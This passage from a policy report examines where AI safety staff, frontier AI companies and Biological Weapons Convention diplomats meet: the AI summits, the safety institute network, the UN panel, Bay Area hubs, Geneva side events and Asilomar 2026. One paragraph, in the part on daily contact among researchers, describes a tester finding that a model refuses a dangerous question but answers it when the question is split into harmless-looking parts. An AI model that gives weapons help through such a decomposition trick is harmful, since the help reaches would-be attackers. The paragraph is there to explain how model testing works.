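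Even a rich country nearby can miss part of the talks. When the Meeting of States Parties ended two days early in December 2025, Meyer used the remaining time for informal consultations because the room and interpreters were already paid for. Belgium pointed out that its experts had gone home. Meyer suggested that they watch online, but Russia objected to broadcasting an informal meeting.

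## Where AI safety staff meet, from the summits to the San Francisco Bay Area

AI safety staff meet government ministers at international summits, which began in Britain in 2023. They meet each other mostly in and around San Francisco. No treaty governs these meetings, and the organisers choose whom to invite. A company scientist can therefore sit at the same table as a minister, but would need a letter from someone else to watch a BWC session.

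### Four AI summits

| Summit | Host | Signatories of the main statement | Role of companies | Biological risk in the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | UK technology department | 28 countries and the EU | Seven published safety policies | Biotechnology named as a special concern |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korean science ministry, with the UK technology department | 27 countries and the EU | 16 made safety commitments | Biological and chemical weapons named, with both treaties |
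| Paris, February 2025 | French presidency, with India as co-chair | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Mostly presented products and investments | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Indian electronics and IT ministry | 86 countries and two international organisations at first | 13 made voluntary commitments | No heading on weapons or disease |

Britain wanted its summit to cover the misuse of AI and the loss of human control over it. The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives biological attacks as an example of misuse. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), governments said they were "especially concerned" about risks in cyber security and biotechnology.

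The guests came mainly from the AI field. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK Government's attendee list, has 27 governments besides the host, 46 universities and civil society groups, 40 industry bodies and seven multilateral organisations. It includes RAND, GovAI, Concordia AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, but not the OPCW, the International Atomic Energy Agency or three of the best-known biosecurity employers (the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, SecureBio and NTI). The United Nations was invited, but the list does not show which office it sent.

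Companies left the Bletchley summit with more to do than most governments did. The companies present agreed to support independent testing of their next models, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Britain used the summit to launch the institute that now employs its virologists.

Of the AI summits, the AI Seoul Summit was the most closely connected to the weapons treaties. In its *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers recognised that a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. They also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the CWC, the BWC and Resolution 1540. They planned to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk to discuss before the Paris summit. China took part but did not sign, according to the UK Government's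 *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The day before, according to the UK Government, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently. Many had published frameworks by the time of the Paris summit, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. But the statement that countries signed in Paris does not mention the governments' thresholds.

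France's summit had a different purpose. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: public services, work, culture and innovation, trust, and global governance. More than 1,000 people came from over 100 countries, and France announced investment commitments of more than 109 billion euros. Talks about dangerous models moved to the roughly 100 side events. CSIS reports that none of the companies with a new safety framework presented it at the summit, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the event a "missed opportunity".

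The New Delhi summit was larger still. The Indian Prime Minister's Office (2026) expected more than 20 heads of state and government, about 60 ministers and over 500 AI leaders. More than 200,000 people registered online, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 begins in New Delhi* (2026). Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that the declaration had seven headings, including secure and trusted AI, science, and economic growth. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that it contained no concrete commitments. The number of signatories later rose to 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

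Between 2023 and 2026 the number of countries signing the summit declarations roughly tripled, while biological weapons, at first a named concern, were not mentioned in the Paris text. The main reason is probably the hosts' priorities, though larger meetings do find it harder to agree on anything specific. Each host wrote the agenda, and France wanted investors while India wanted wider access to AI. A host that cared about biological risk could put it back on the agenda.

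### The 2027 summit in Geneva

The next summit will be held at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from the Swiss communications office, calls it the fifth in the series and gives its theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government's delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

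The summit will be held for the first time in the city where the BWC meets, and in the same year that the treaty's next review conference is due. Diplomats posted there who could not normally justify a flight to an AI summit could attend this one without flying. Switzerland has also given its foreign ministry a larger role than most earlier hosts did. The Swiss Federal Council planned for the foreign ministry to organise the summit jointly with the department responsible for communications. After holding a preparatory workshop, the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) noted that the foreign ministry's project lead is an ambassador, Markus Reubi.

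None of this guarantees that a disarmament diplomat will attend, because the host still decides whom to invite and a mission may send its technology attaché instead. The published priorities are broad enough to include biological weapons but do not mention them. The "Road to Geneva" preparatory events are probably the best opportunity to change that, because they are open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

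### How a summit differs from a treaty meeting

Nobody has a right to attend an AI summit, whereas a BWC state party can attend the treaty's meetings even if every other government would prefer it to stay away. Russia, one of the most active delegations in the BWC talks, was not on the list for Bletchley. A host can leave out a likely objector, but then it cannot claim that the objector has accepted the result.

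Company heads also have a different status. Bletchley's organisers divided about 100 places roughly among ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). In New Delhi the prime minister held a round table with chief executives. The practice has spread to older meetings too. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were due to join the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, in France in June 2026, according to Constantin's *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit* (2026). Including company heads is practical because a company can change a model's safeguards without waiting for a law. But a chief executive who attends is also lobbying the governments that may regulate the company.

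Summit statements are not binding, and a state that dislikes one can decline to sign. Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security, while the United States reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. The other countries signed anyway, whereas in the BWC Working Group either objection could have blocked the whole report.

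The drawback is that nobody is responsible for following up on promises. The summits have no permanent members or secretariat, so each host chooses whom to invite and what to carry over from earlier summits. A BWC delegate can hold other governments to a decision from 2022, but a minister in Paris who wanted to ask about the Seoul thresholds had no agenda item for doing so. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits.

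Technology and science ministries ran most of the AI summits, but they rarely lead BWC delegations. A diplomat who works on the BWC in Geneva may not know that their own government signed a statement in Seoul that names the treaty.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Government testers have a smaller group of their own. In a declaration separate from the ministers' statement, the AI Seoul Summit (2024), ten countries and the EU agreed to encourage networks among AI safety institutes. The resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

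The network's members met again in Paris around the 2025 summit, and in San Diego that December, during a large machine-learning conference there. They also dropped "safety" from the network's name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Meeting alongside a research conference suits staff who would attend it anyway, but a diplomat or public health official would have little other reason to be there.

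In the Seoul statement, ministers planned for the institutes to share good practice and test data "as appropriate". That qualification matters a lot in biology. An institute can safely give nine partners a set of questions in several languages, but a detailed test of whether a model can help with a dangerous pathogen may also help an attacker. Testers with security clearances may also be unable to discuss their results with foreign colleagues. The most sensitive exchanges are therefore more likely between two governments that already share intelligence than across the full network. Kenya is the network's only African member, and China is not a member.

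### The UN's panel and dialogue

The United Nations has the wide membership that the network lacks. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists 40 members from 37 countries, including eight members from African countries and two each from the United States, China and Germany. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, and all members serve in a personal capacity.

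The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, the year after its creation. BWC members have argued about a scientific body for much longer. The comparison is a little unfair, because the General Assembly can create a panel by vote and nobody expects this one to examine whether a state has broken a treaty. Still, it shows that governments can quickly agree to take non-binding scientific advice.

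Biology is a small part of the panel's work. Its summary lists biotechnology alongside fraud, hacking and disinformation as areas where AI might help inexperienced people cause harm. The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A BWC delegate could cite that finding to argue that the treaty should have its own scientists.

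The accompanying Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026 and drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to the Swiss news agency's report in La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Geneva also hosts AI for Good, a yearly UN event with an exhibition, training and competitions. In 2025, AI for Good and a linked meeting on the information society attracted over 11,000 participants from 169 countries, according to Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 puts Geneva at centre* (2026). A poorer country's Geneva mission can easily attend such events, but they are far too large for a biologist and a delegate to meet by accident, and most of the programme is unrelated to weapons.

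### Separate summits on military AI

Foreign and defence ministries lead another series of summits, on responsible AI in the military domain, held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The subject is more familiar to disarmament diplomats, since many already follow the talks on autonomous weapons. About 60 countries endorsed the Seoul document, which included a call to prevent AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

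The division between civil and military AI does not fit biological weapons well. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) applies only to civil uses, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Terrorist misuse of a commercial chatbot is a subject for these summits, and the ministers at Seoul wrote only about non-state actors. A government laboratory's use of a similar model in a secret weapons programme looks more like a military matter. The BWC is meant to prevent both, so its delegates must follow both discussions. Shaw and colleagues warn that nuclear and biological arms control can be overlooked in these larger discussions.

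### The San Francisco Bay Area

Most people who do AI safety work can see their colleagues without waiting for a summit. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google's is in Mountain View, about an hour south by car. The American government's testing centre also has staff in San Francisco. At least seven of the eight company jobs compared earlier were open to someone living in the San Francisco Bay Area.

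Several non-profit research groups are based in Berkeley, across the bay, including METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete by themselves. Constellation, which runs the Astra Fellowship, and FAR.AI, which leads the EU's contract on weapons risks, both provide desks to researchers from different organisations. A visitor can spend a few weeks at one of these offices and meet people from a dozen employers at lunch.

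Lighthaven, a former inn in the same Berkeley neighbourhood, hosts larger conferences and workshops on AI, including The Curve, which brings together company staff, policy specialists and critics of the industry. The Bay Area edition of Effective Altruism Global, a conference for people who try to do the most good with their money or careers, usually takes place once a year and has many sessions on AI and biosecurity. The Asilomar conference centre is about two hours south of San Francisco. Biologists discussed the risks of genetic engineering there in 1975, and AI and weapons experts met there in April 2026.

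Effective Altruism Global takes applications and asks people about their work and plans, while smaller workshops tend to start from a list of people the organisers know, who then suggest others. Shared offices also select their members. In Berkeley, a newcomer usually needs a recommendation, whereas the BWC's support unit will register anyone who has the right letter and meets the deadline. Few of the AI safety meetings publish guest lists, so one cannot count participants by employer or nationality as one can for a treaty session.

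#### What daily contact makes possible

A BWC delegate and a foreign colleague may see each other for 15 days a year, while AI researchers in neighbouring offices can meet 15 times in a month. An outside tester might find that a model refuses a dangerous question in English but answers it when it is split into harmless-looking parts. The tester can ask a company engineer that afternoon whether the filter reads each message separately, adjust the test and try again the next day. A delegate who has to write home with a technical question may not get an answer that fast.

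People also learn things that nobody writes down, such as which published test has become too easy or which team is about to lose its biologist. They find jobs this way too. This helps explain why staff move so easily among companies, institutes and non-profits, and why they often share the same assumptions. Colleagues who meet every day can correct each other's mistakes quickly, but they may be slow to notice ones they all make.

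Even insiders who meet daily cannot share everything they know. Employees of rival companies cannot freely discuss unreleased models, and responsible biologists do not describe dangerous methods in casual conversation. Shared offices are probably better for improving tests than for comparing the results.

Biorisk work is also less concentrated in the Bay Area than AI safety work in general. SecureBio is in Massachusetts, the Johns Hopkins centre is in Baltimore and IBBIS is in Geneva. Many biologists have more need to be near a laboratory, hospital or government client than near a company that builds AI models.

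### London and Washington

London is the strongest centre for AI safety outside the United States. It is home to Google DeepMind's headquarters, most of the AI Security Institute's testers, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which advises the British government. Safety researchers also share an office at the London Initiative for Safe AI. Unlike the Bay Area, London has a foreign ministry. The officials who represent Britain at BWC sessions and the government's AI testers both work in the centre of the city, so they can meet without travelling. Geneva is less than two hours away by plane.

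People go to Washington for access to government. NTI and the Horizon fellowship are there, and RAND has a large office nearby. Anthropic offered two of its weapons jobs in Washington as an alternative to San Francisco. The jobs cover chemical weapons and intelligence on misuse, which officials care about directly. Staff with security clearances can also read and discuss classified material in Washington, but not in a shared office in Berkeley. Washington staff are more likely than Bay Area researchers to know the officials who write a delegation's instructions, although the 2025 layoffs removed many of those officials.

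### Who cannot get there

A disarmament diplomat in Geneva is nine time zones from San Francisco, and an official based in their home capital may be further away. Paying for the flight and hotel would leave less money for attending the next treaty session. AI workshops have no equivalent of the BWC's sponsorship programme, so a workshop that wants a delegate from a poorer country has to find the money itself.

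Visas are another obstacle. Citizens of about 40 mostly rich countries can visit the United States without one, while most others need an interview, sometimes after a long wait. In June 2025 the United States also began barring or restricting visitors from a list of countries, many of them in Africa, and it has since lengthened the list. A 1947 agreement obliges the United States to admit delegates to UN meetings in New York, though disputes still occur. The agreement does not cover people invited to a conference in Berkeley.

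Even rich countries organise special trips to the Bay Area. Swissnex, the Swiss government's network for science and innovation, planned a week in San Francisco for 16 to 20 November 2026, with visits to leading AI laboratories and discussions with researchers, investors and critics. Participants are then due to help run a side event at the Geneva summit. The week is a sensible introduction for outsiders, but a small African or Pacific state has no equivalent network, and one week cannot replace the contacts that local staff build over years.

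The summits have become easier for poorer countries to attend. Three African governments (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) were on the list for Bletchley. India, the first host from the developing world, invited more than a hundred countries. But as more governments came, the summits shifted their focus away from dangerous models. Discussions of how to test a model for biological risk still take place mainly in Britain and the United States.

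### The case for small, closed meetings

Before Bletchley, the UK Government argued for limiting numbers because it needed "a small and focused discussion" among people who had already thought about the subject. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the event, also pointed to the small venue, UKTN reported.

The argument for meeting in private is stronger for biology than for most subjects, because a frank account of where a model helped could also help an attacker. Company staff also speak more freely about a weak safeguard when journalists and competitors are absent. BWC delegates likewise negotiate their hardest paragraphs in private.

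Every state party may attend a private BWC session, so closing it excludes observers but not the governments affected by the result. But a closed AI workshop can exclude whole countries unintentionally, because the organisers did not know whom to ask. Half of the 40 industry bodies at Bletchley had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Some of that imbalance reflects where the companies are, but governments and civil society groups are not so concentrated.

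Organisers can reduce the problem without opening every meeting. Britain held four official events before Bletchley with outside bodies such as the Royal Society and took questions from the public online. France set up contact groups in which more than 800 people took part from the summer of 2024. The first preparatory round table for Geneva, in April 2026, was by invitation, but the organisers also asked anyone interested to send written proposals, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026). Sending a proposal costs much less than flying to Switzerland, but it does not let the writer answer objections on the spot, as the 40 people at the workshop could.

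## People and meetings that connect the two groups

### Who came to the BWC from outside government

None of the people registered for the BWC Working Group's August 2025 session gave a frontier AI company or an AI safety institute as their employer. This includes the members of the 122 national delegations as well as the non-governmental participants. The participant list has 83 non-governmental entries from 28 organisations, but one name appears twice, so there were probably 82 people. Eight universities account for 21 of the entries, and most of the others come from non-profit organisations that work on disease, biological weapons or arms control.

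Only two of the 83 entries mention AI. One is an AI programme officer at INHR, a small organisation in Geneva and the United States that runs unofficial dialogues. The other is Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, whom NTI registered. Five of the ten people NTI registered worked for other organisations. Three of those five, including Tse, were the speakers at NTI's side event on AI and biology, which NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025) announced. NTI could have registered a biologist from an AI company in the same way by adding one more name to its letter.

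The list gives one employer for each person, so it may miss some connections, such as a consultant whose clients include AI companies. But a full-time employee of OpenAI or the British institute would have had little reason to register as anything else.

### Company speakers at BWC side events

On 20 August 2026, Sam Arnett of OpenAI, Justin Taylor of Anthropic and Xu Jia of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory briefed BWC delegates in Geneva on what current models can and cannot do. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins centre also spoke at the session. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a non-profit in Geneva, organised it, according to UNODA's session programme.

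The companies' briefing was one of several events on AI that organisers held for BWC delegates in the space of a year.

| Date | Organiser | Speakers from the AI field |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | NTI | Concordia AI |
| 12 December 2025 | INHR | None |
| 15 December 2025 | United States | No names given for the panel |
| 5 February 2026 (online) | UNIDIR and the BWC support unit | European AI Office, Future of Life Institute, Concordia AI |
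| 12 February 2026 | United States | Industry panel, no names given |
| 17 August 2026 | UNODA and AI Safety Asia | AI Safety Asia |
| 19 August 2026 | United States and Germany | No employers given |
| 20 August 2026 | Simon Institute | OpenAI, Anthropic, Shanghai AI Laboratory |

Friederike Grosse-Holz of the European AI Office's safety unit spoke at the online briefing in February, according to UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026). The working group met four days later, so delegates could have drawn on her remarks during that session's talks on the proposed science body. A week after the briefing, the US State Department invited "experts from industry" to discuss AI, but UNODA's programme does not name them. Someone from an AI company may therefore have spoken in Geneva before August.

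Some of these events were evidently meant for delegates who knew little about AI. The flyer for the American event in December 2025, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists three discussion questions, the first of which is "What exactly is AI?" The simulation on 17 August had diplomats manage the response to an outbreak involving AI and required no technical background.

The companies' briefing ran from 9.00 to 9.45, before the day's formal session, and its four speakers shared the time with a discussion. An event on the biosafety workforce took place at the same time in another room, so a delegate working alone had to choose between them. The programme does not show how many people came. The speakers had time to explain that a model can now help with some laboratory planning, but could hardly have explained why three chemists testing the same model can disagree about how much it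 helps.

### The Asilomar conference of April 2026

A longer meeting took place on 8 and 9 April 2026 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre at the Middlebury Institute in nearby Monterey, organised it. More than 100 people attended, including staff of frontier AI companies, American national laboratories, universities and several foreign ministries, according to the centre's own report, *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026). The centre thanked George C. Lee II, a Middlebury graduate who works at Goldman Sachs, for paying for the meeting. Lee also spoke on a panel.

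There is no public guest list, but the programme, *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), names 42 speakers, moderators and discussion leaders. The table groups them by the employer listed for each in the programme.

| Present employer | People |
|---|---|
| Middlebury Institute, including the organising centre | 16 |
| Other universities | 9 |
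| Think tanks and non-profit organisations | 7 |
| Frontier AI companies (OpenAI and Google DeepMind) | 2 |
| Other companies | 2 |
| US national laboratories | 2 |
| Foreign ministry (Switzerland) | 1 |
| UN body (UNIDIR) | 1 |
| National nuclear control body (South Korea) | 1 |
| Independent consultant | 1 |
| Total | 42 |

The programme lists a past government post for four of the 42. Rebecca Hersman had run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction. Mallory Stewart had been an assistant secretary of state, Richard Johnson a deputy assistant secretary of defence, and Dimitri Kusnezov an under secretary of homeland security. The true number is higher, since Rose Gottemoeller, listed under Stanford University, is a former deputy secretary-general of NATO. All five held senior posts in Washington, so the conference brought AI companies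 together more with former American officials than with diplomats from the countries that negotiate in Geneva.

One panel did include both a serving diplomat and a company employee. On the first afternoon, an official of the Swiss foreign ministry and Paige Kunkle of Google DeepMind discussed for 75 minutes how to stop people using AI to acquire nuclear or biological weapons. The Swiss official then helped lead a smaller discussion on governance. That evening, participants could continue such conversations informally at a reception around a bonfire.

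The programme gave more attention to nuclear weapons than to biological ones. Only one of its six breakout groups covered biological threats, and much of the second day dealt with how AI might affect escalation between states. Neither Anthropic nor any AI safety institute had a speaker. Their staff may have attended, but the conference's published record is a better guide to what arms control experts think about AI than to how testers work.

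#### Seven principles

The conference led to seven principles, published in June by Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. The five members of the conference secretariat adopted them after hearing the participants, who did not vote on them. In brief, the principles are that:

- AI must protect human survival and never weaken the barriers to using nuclear or biological weapons
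- people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons
- AI governance must strengthen nonproliferation and stability between states
- AI developers must help to anticipate risks, and assess new abilities before they release a model
- monitoring and verification with AI must be responsible, with people accountable for the result
- governance must include the whole world and fit with treaties such as the NPT and the BWC
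- AI must not enable disinformation or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities

The fourth principle is the most relevant to biorisk staff. Under it, companies, described as "geopolitical actors", should support stronger oversight as risks grow. The principle includes no threshold, test or deadline, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already test their models before release, so a company could accept it without changing what its biologists do.

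Shaw and colleagues, who include three of the five people who wrote the principles, write that several leading AI companies and a number of states have endorsed the need to continue the Asilomar meetings, but they do not name the companies or states. A second conference is due in April 2027, with UNIDIR and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab as partners. UNIDIR already trains diplomats in Geneva, so its involvement could bring in more people who work on the treaties.

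### Careers that cross from weapons policy to AI

Johnson is the clearest example of a move from government weapons policy to an AI company. After leaving the Pentagon he joined OpenAI, where he is the national security risk mitigation lead, according to the Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt* (2026). Two months after Asilomar, he was due to speak on AI and biological threats at the Atlantic Council in Washington, alongside Anthropic's Justin Taylor. Anthropic sent Taylor, who works on weapons safeguards, to Geneva in August. A few people seem to represent the AI companies at most meetings on weapons.

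Hersman moved from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency to GovAI, where she is a senior fellow. GovAI also gave a temporary fellowship to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who had worked on relations with China.

Mallory Stewart went from the State Department to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank that she now leads. Her case is a little different because she still works mainly on weapons. Her organisation sent three people to the BWC session in August 2025, and she spoke about AI at Asilomar the following April.

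Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist, served as a UN weapons inspector in Iraq and later founded Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm that tested Anthropic's Claude for biological risks in 2023. The firm has since become part of Deloitte, which helped develop virology tasks for Anthropic's tests in 2026. Inspectors and testers both need practical knowledge of how people make biological weapons. Inspectors use it to judge whether equipment and records fit the explanation given for them, and testers use it to judge whether a model's plausible plan would work in a laboratory.

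INHR's president, Eric Richardson, is also a former diplomat. He has presented INHR's work on AI and biology at the BWC, and he was listed as a speaker on a panel in the official programme of the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 (*AI Safety and Biosecurity in Asia* (2026)). James Shinn, a former US assistant secretary of defence who advises the AI company Cognition, was listed for the same panel.

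All these people left government or the UN before they began working on AI. Jade Leung and Collin Burns moved the other way, from AI companies to government bodies that test models. Leung went from OpenAI to Britain's AI Security Institute, and Burns went from Anthropic to the American testing centre. None of the participant lists, programmes or staff biographies described in these sections shows anyone moving from an AI company to a foreign ministry's disarmament office, or a serving diplomat on loan to an AI company.

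The companies pay far more than a ministry could, which probably explains part of this, but American politics may explain more. Senior officials often leave when a new president takes office, and the State Department's layoffs in 2025 put other experts on the job market. Shaw and colleagues write that some AI companies have begun to hire people to think about security but that the pool of qualified candidates is "shallow". Hiring former officials gives companies people who know how governments think about weapons, but it doesn't bring anyone who knows about models into the ministries.

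These careers are a skewed sample because conference programmes favour senior people and Americans. A Kenyan or Indian official who moved into AI work might never appear in them, and many people who move between the two groups may be too junior to speak in public.

Governments could temporarily add outside experts to their delegations instead of waiting for people to change careers. In August 2025, Ireland's BWC delegation included a microbiologist from Trinity College Dublin. A government could similarly bring a model tester for a week, and would not have to match the tester's salary for years.

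### The OPCW's meeting with technology companies

The OPCW brought in AI companies earlier than the BWC did, meeting with them 28 months before OpenAI and Anthropic briefed BWC delegates. *Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Kiyaei and Roul, 2025) describes an expert meeting that the OPCW held in April 2024 with IBM, Google DeepMind, Accenture and several academic institutions. The participants discussed how AI affects verification, chemical analysis and assistance to member states.

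The contact continued in 2025, when all three companies supplied members or speakers to the OPCW's AI working group. The April meeting probably helped the OPCW find some of these people. The OPCW's Director-General can also invite experts without every member government approving the guest list. The BWC's support unit has had to rely more on partners such as UNIDIR and the Simon Institute.

The German foreign ministry hosted a conference in Berlin on AI and weapons of mass destruction in June 2024, and a global conference on AI and the CWC followed in Rabat that October. The OPCW then paid four research teams to look for ways to use AI in verification and detection. Much of this activity concerned using AI to support the treaty, and only some of it addressed what an attacker might learn from a model.

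The evidence for the April meeting is thin. Kiyaei and Roul mention it in one line of a statement they prepared on behalf of non-governmental groups for the OPCW's 2025 conference, without giving names or conclusions. They also used the statement to ask the OPCW to include civil society groups in its later work on AI and to pay for their training, because a small organisation cannot send staff to The Hague, Rabat and Shanghai as easily as Google DeepMind can.

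### The INHR dialogue

INHR and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, run an unofficial dialogue that is mainly about military AI safety. The participants are retired generals, diplomats, subject experts and people from companies, and they come from 13 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India. In May 2024 the dialogue set up a working group on AI and biology, whose members met in Thailand, the United States and online. According to INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), they consulted experts during 2025 at the AI for Good summit and the BWC in Geneva, and at an AI conference in Shanghai.

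This route included AI for Good and the Shanghai conference, which attract technologists, and the BWC, which attracts diplomats. Members of the group took part as individuals, so a Russian or American participant could discuss an idea without committing their government to it.

The group made 20 recommendations, including training a workforce that understands both AI and biology, and building governments' capacity to attack models in search of dangerous abilities. It warned testers not to make something dangerous in a laboratory to confirm a suspected danger, and suggested harmless substitute experiments. It also proposed that each government name one technical contact point for AI and biology. This could help a BWC delegate who does not know which ministry to ask, if the contact point has enough staff to answer.

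In one recommendation, the group asked governments to consider a BWC process that would give states parties scientific support on AI and other new technologies. INHR launched the recommendations in Geneva on 12 December 2025, with speakers from China, the United States and India (INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity & Recommendations for Governments* (2025)). It was the last day of the working group's session, when delegates had little time for anything but the draft.

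The advice reached the building where the treaty is negotiated, but any effect on the treaty text is hard to find. The draft already included a science body, so INHR was supporting an existing proposal. Fourteen organisations endorsed the recommendations, but no government or frontier AI company did. The endorsers included Concordia AI, IBBIS, the Johns Hopkins centre, Tianjin University's biosafety centre and St Petersburg State University. The Center for a New American Security helped draft the recommendations but has a policy of not endorsing such documents.

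The small circle around the dialogue seems to have stayed in contact after its launch at a treaty meeting in Geneva. Ravindra Singh Panwar, a retired Indian general who spoke at the launch, was due to join Richardson two months later on the panel at the AI summit in New Delhi. P. T. Nhean of AI Safety Asia, who helped present the outbreak simulation for diplomats in Geneva that August, was due to join the same panel.

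### Four views of what should change

The people who want closer contact disagree about whether it needs a new institution. Hanfling and Tewell, writing for the German Marshall Fund, want technical experts to work alongside diplomats, but they say the world has enough biosecurity institutions and should make the existing ones work together. Their main reason is that officials in an outbreak need to find a laboratory, a medicine or a specialist in another country within days, and they will do this faster if the experts already know and trust one another.

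This argument works better for emergencies than for treaty talks. A doctor who has a contact at the right laboratory can save days during an outbreak, but the BWC has spent years on disputes that personal contacts would not settle. Adding experts to delegations would also be easiest for countries that already have large delegations.

Shaw and colleagues propose a new forum where AI developers, governments and weapons experts could compare what they know. They argue that each group sees part of the problem and that this "missing standing forum" would allow anticipatory arms control, their term for agreeing on limits before a technology spreads. They consider waiting risky because a company can release a model faster than states can negotiate, and its users may soon depend on it. Their proposal follows the example of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War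 discussed nuclear weapons from 1957.

Pugwash could draw on scientists who knew how the weapons worked and could talk to their own governments. An AI forum would need company staff with similar standing at home and permission to speak. It would also need people from outside the rich West. Shaw and colleagues accept that a forum run by powerful Western states and their companies would lack legitimacy. They want the next meetings to include people who are not already convinced that AI matters for weapons, but the 2026 programme suggests they have not yet brought in a broad enough group.

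#### AI researchers as arms control researchers

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that the AI field should do more in arms control. They work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which also supplied a science adviser to the American BWC delegation in August 2025. They write about military AI and mention biological weapons mostly in passing, but their argument about expertise applies to both.

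Fujimoto and Benz start from how inspectors check nuclear agreements. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missile but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, without much disruption to the missile base. No equivalent instrument exists for AI, and researchers cannot yet examine a model and prove to a suspicious government that the model lacks a dangerous ability or will behave as promised. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that diplomats cannot solve this problem alone and that AI researchers must take a leading role in developing verification tools. One idea is to monitor how much computing power a country devotes to military AI, since computing power is easier to measure than a model's abilities.

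The missile example also shows a limit of their proposal. Washington and Moscow had already decided to ban the SS-20 and needed a way to check compliance, whereas BWC members have not agreed that they want inspections. Fujimoto and Benz blame the failure of BWC verification on the number of companies and governments involved, the spread of biological research around the world, and the fact that most of the work has peaceful uses. All three problems also apply to AI, and a better detector would remove only part of the difficulty.

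They set out the case against arms control fairly. Openness can expose a country's weaknesses to an enemy, and some critics think agreements cannot change conflicting interests. They answer that the danger makes some compromise necessary. This explains why they want an agreement, but not why a distrustful government would sign one. They also advise AI researchers to learn how arms control experts think about verification and deterrence before proposing solutions.

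#### Doubts among former negotiators

Former officials tend to be less hopeful than the AI safety community. For a 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Kimmel polled seven people who took part in official talks between the United States and China, and six who work on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. He asked them to rate how valuable and how likely progress would be on 12 possible topics for talks on AI between the two countries.

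The two groups broadly agreed that the topics were valuable but differed on what governments could achieve. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, biological safeguards and the use of AI by people trying to make weapons were among the best topics, because both governments have an interest in stopping terrorists.

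Thirteen people are too few to represent two professions, and Kimmel found them through his own contacts and their referrals. The poll also concerned two governments, not 189. Still, the former officials had specific failures to recall. In 2022 China suspended several dialogues after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the Chinese military did not connect a call from the American defence secretary, although the two countries had a crisis telephone line.

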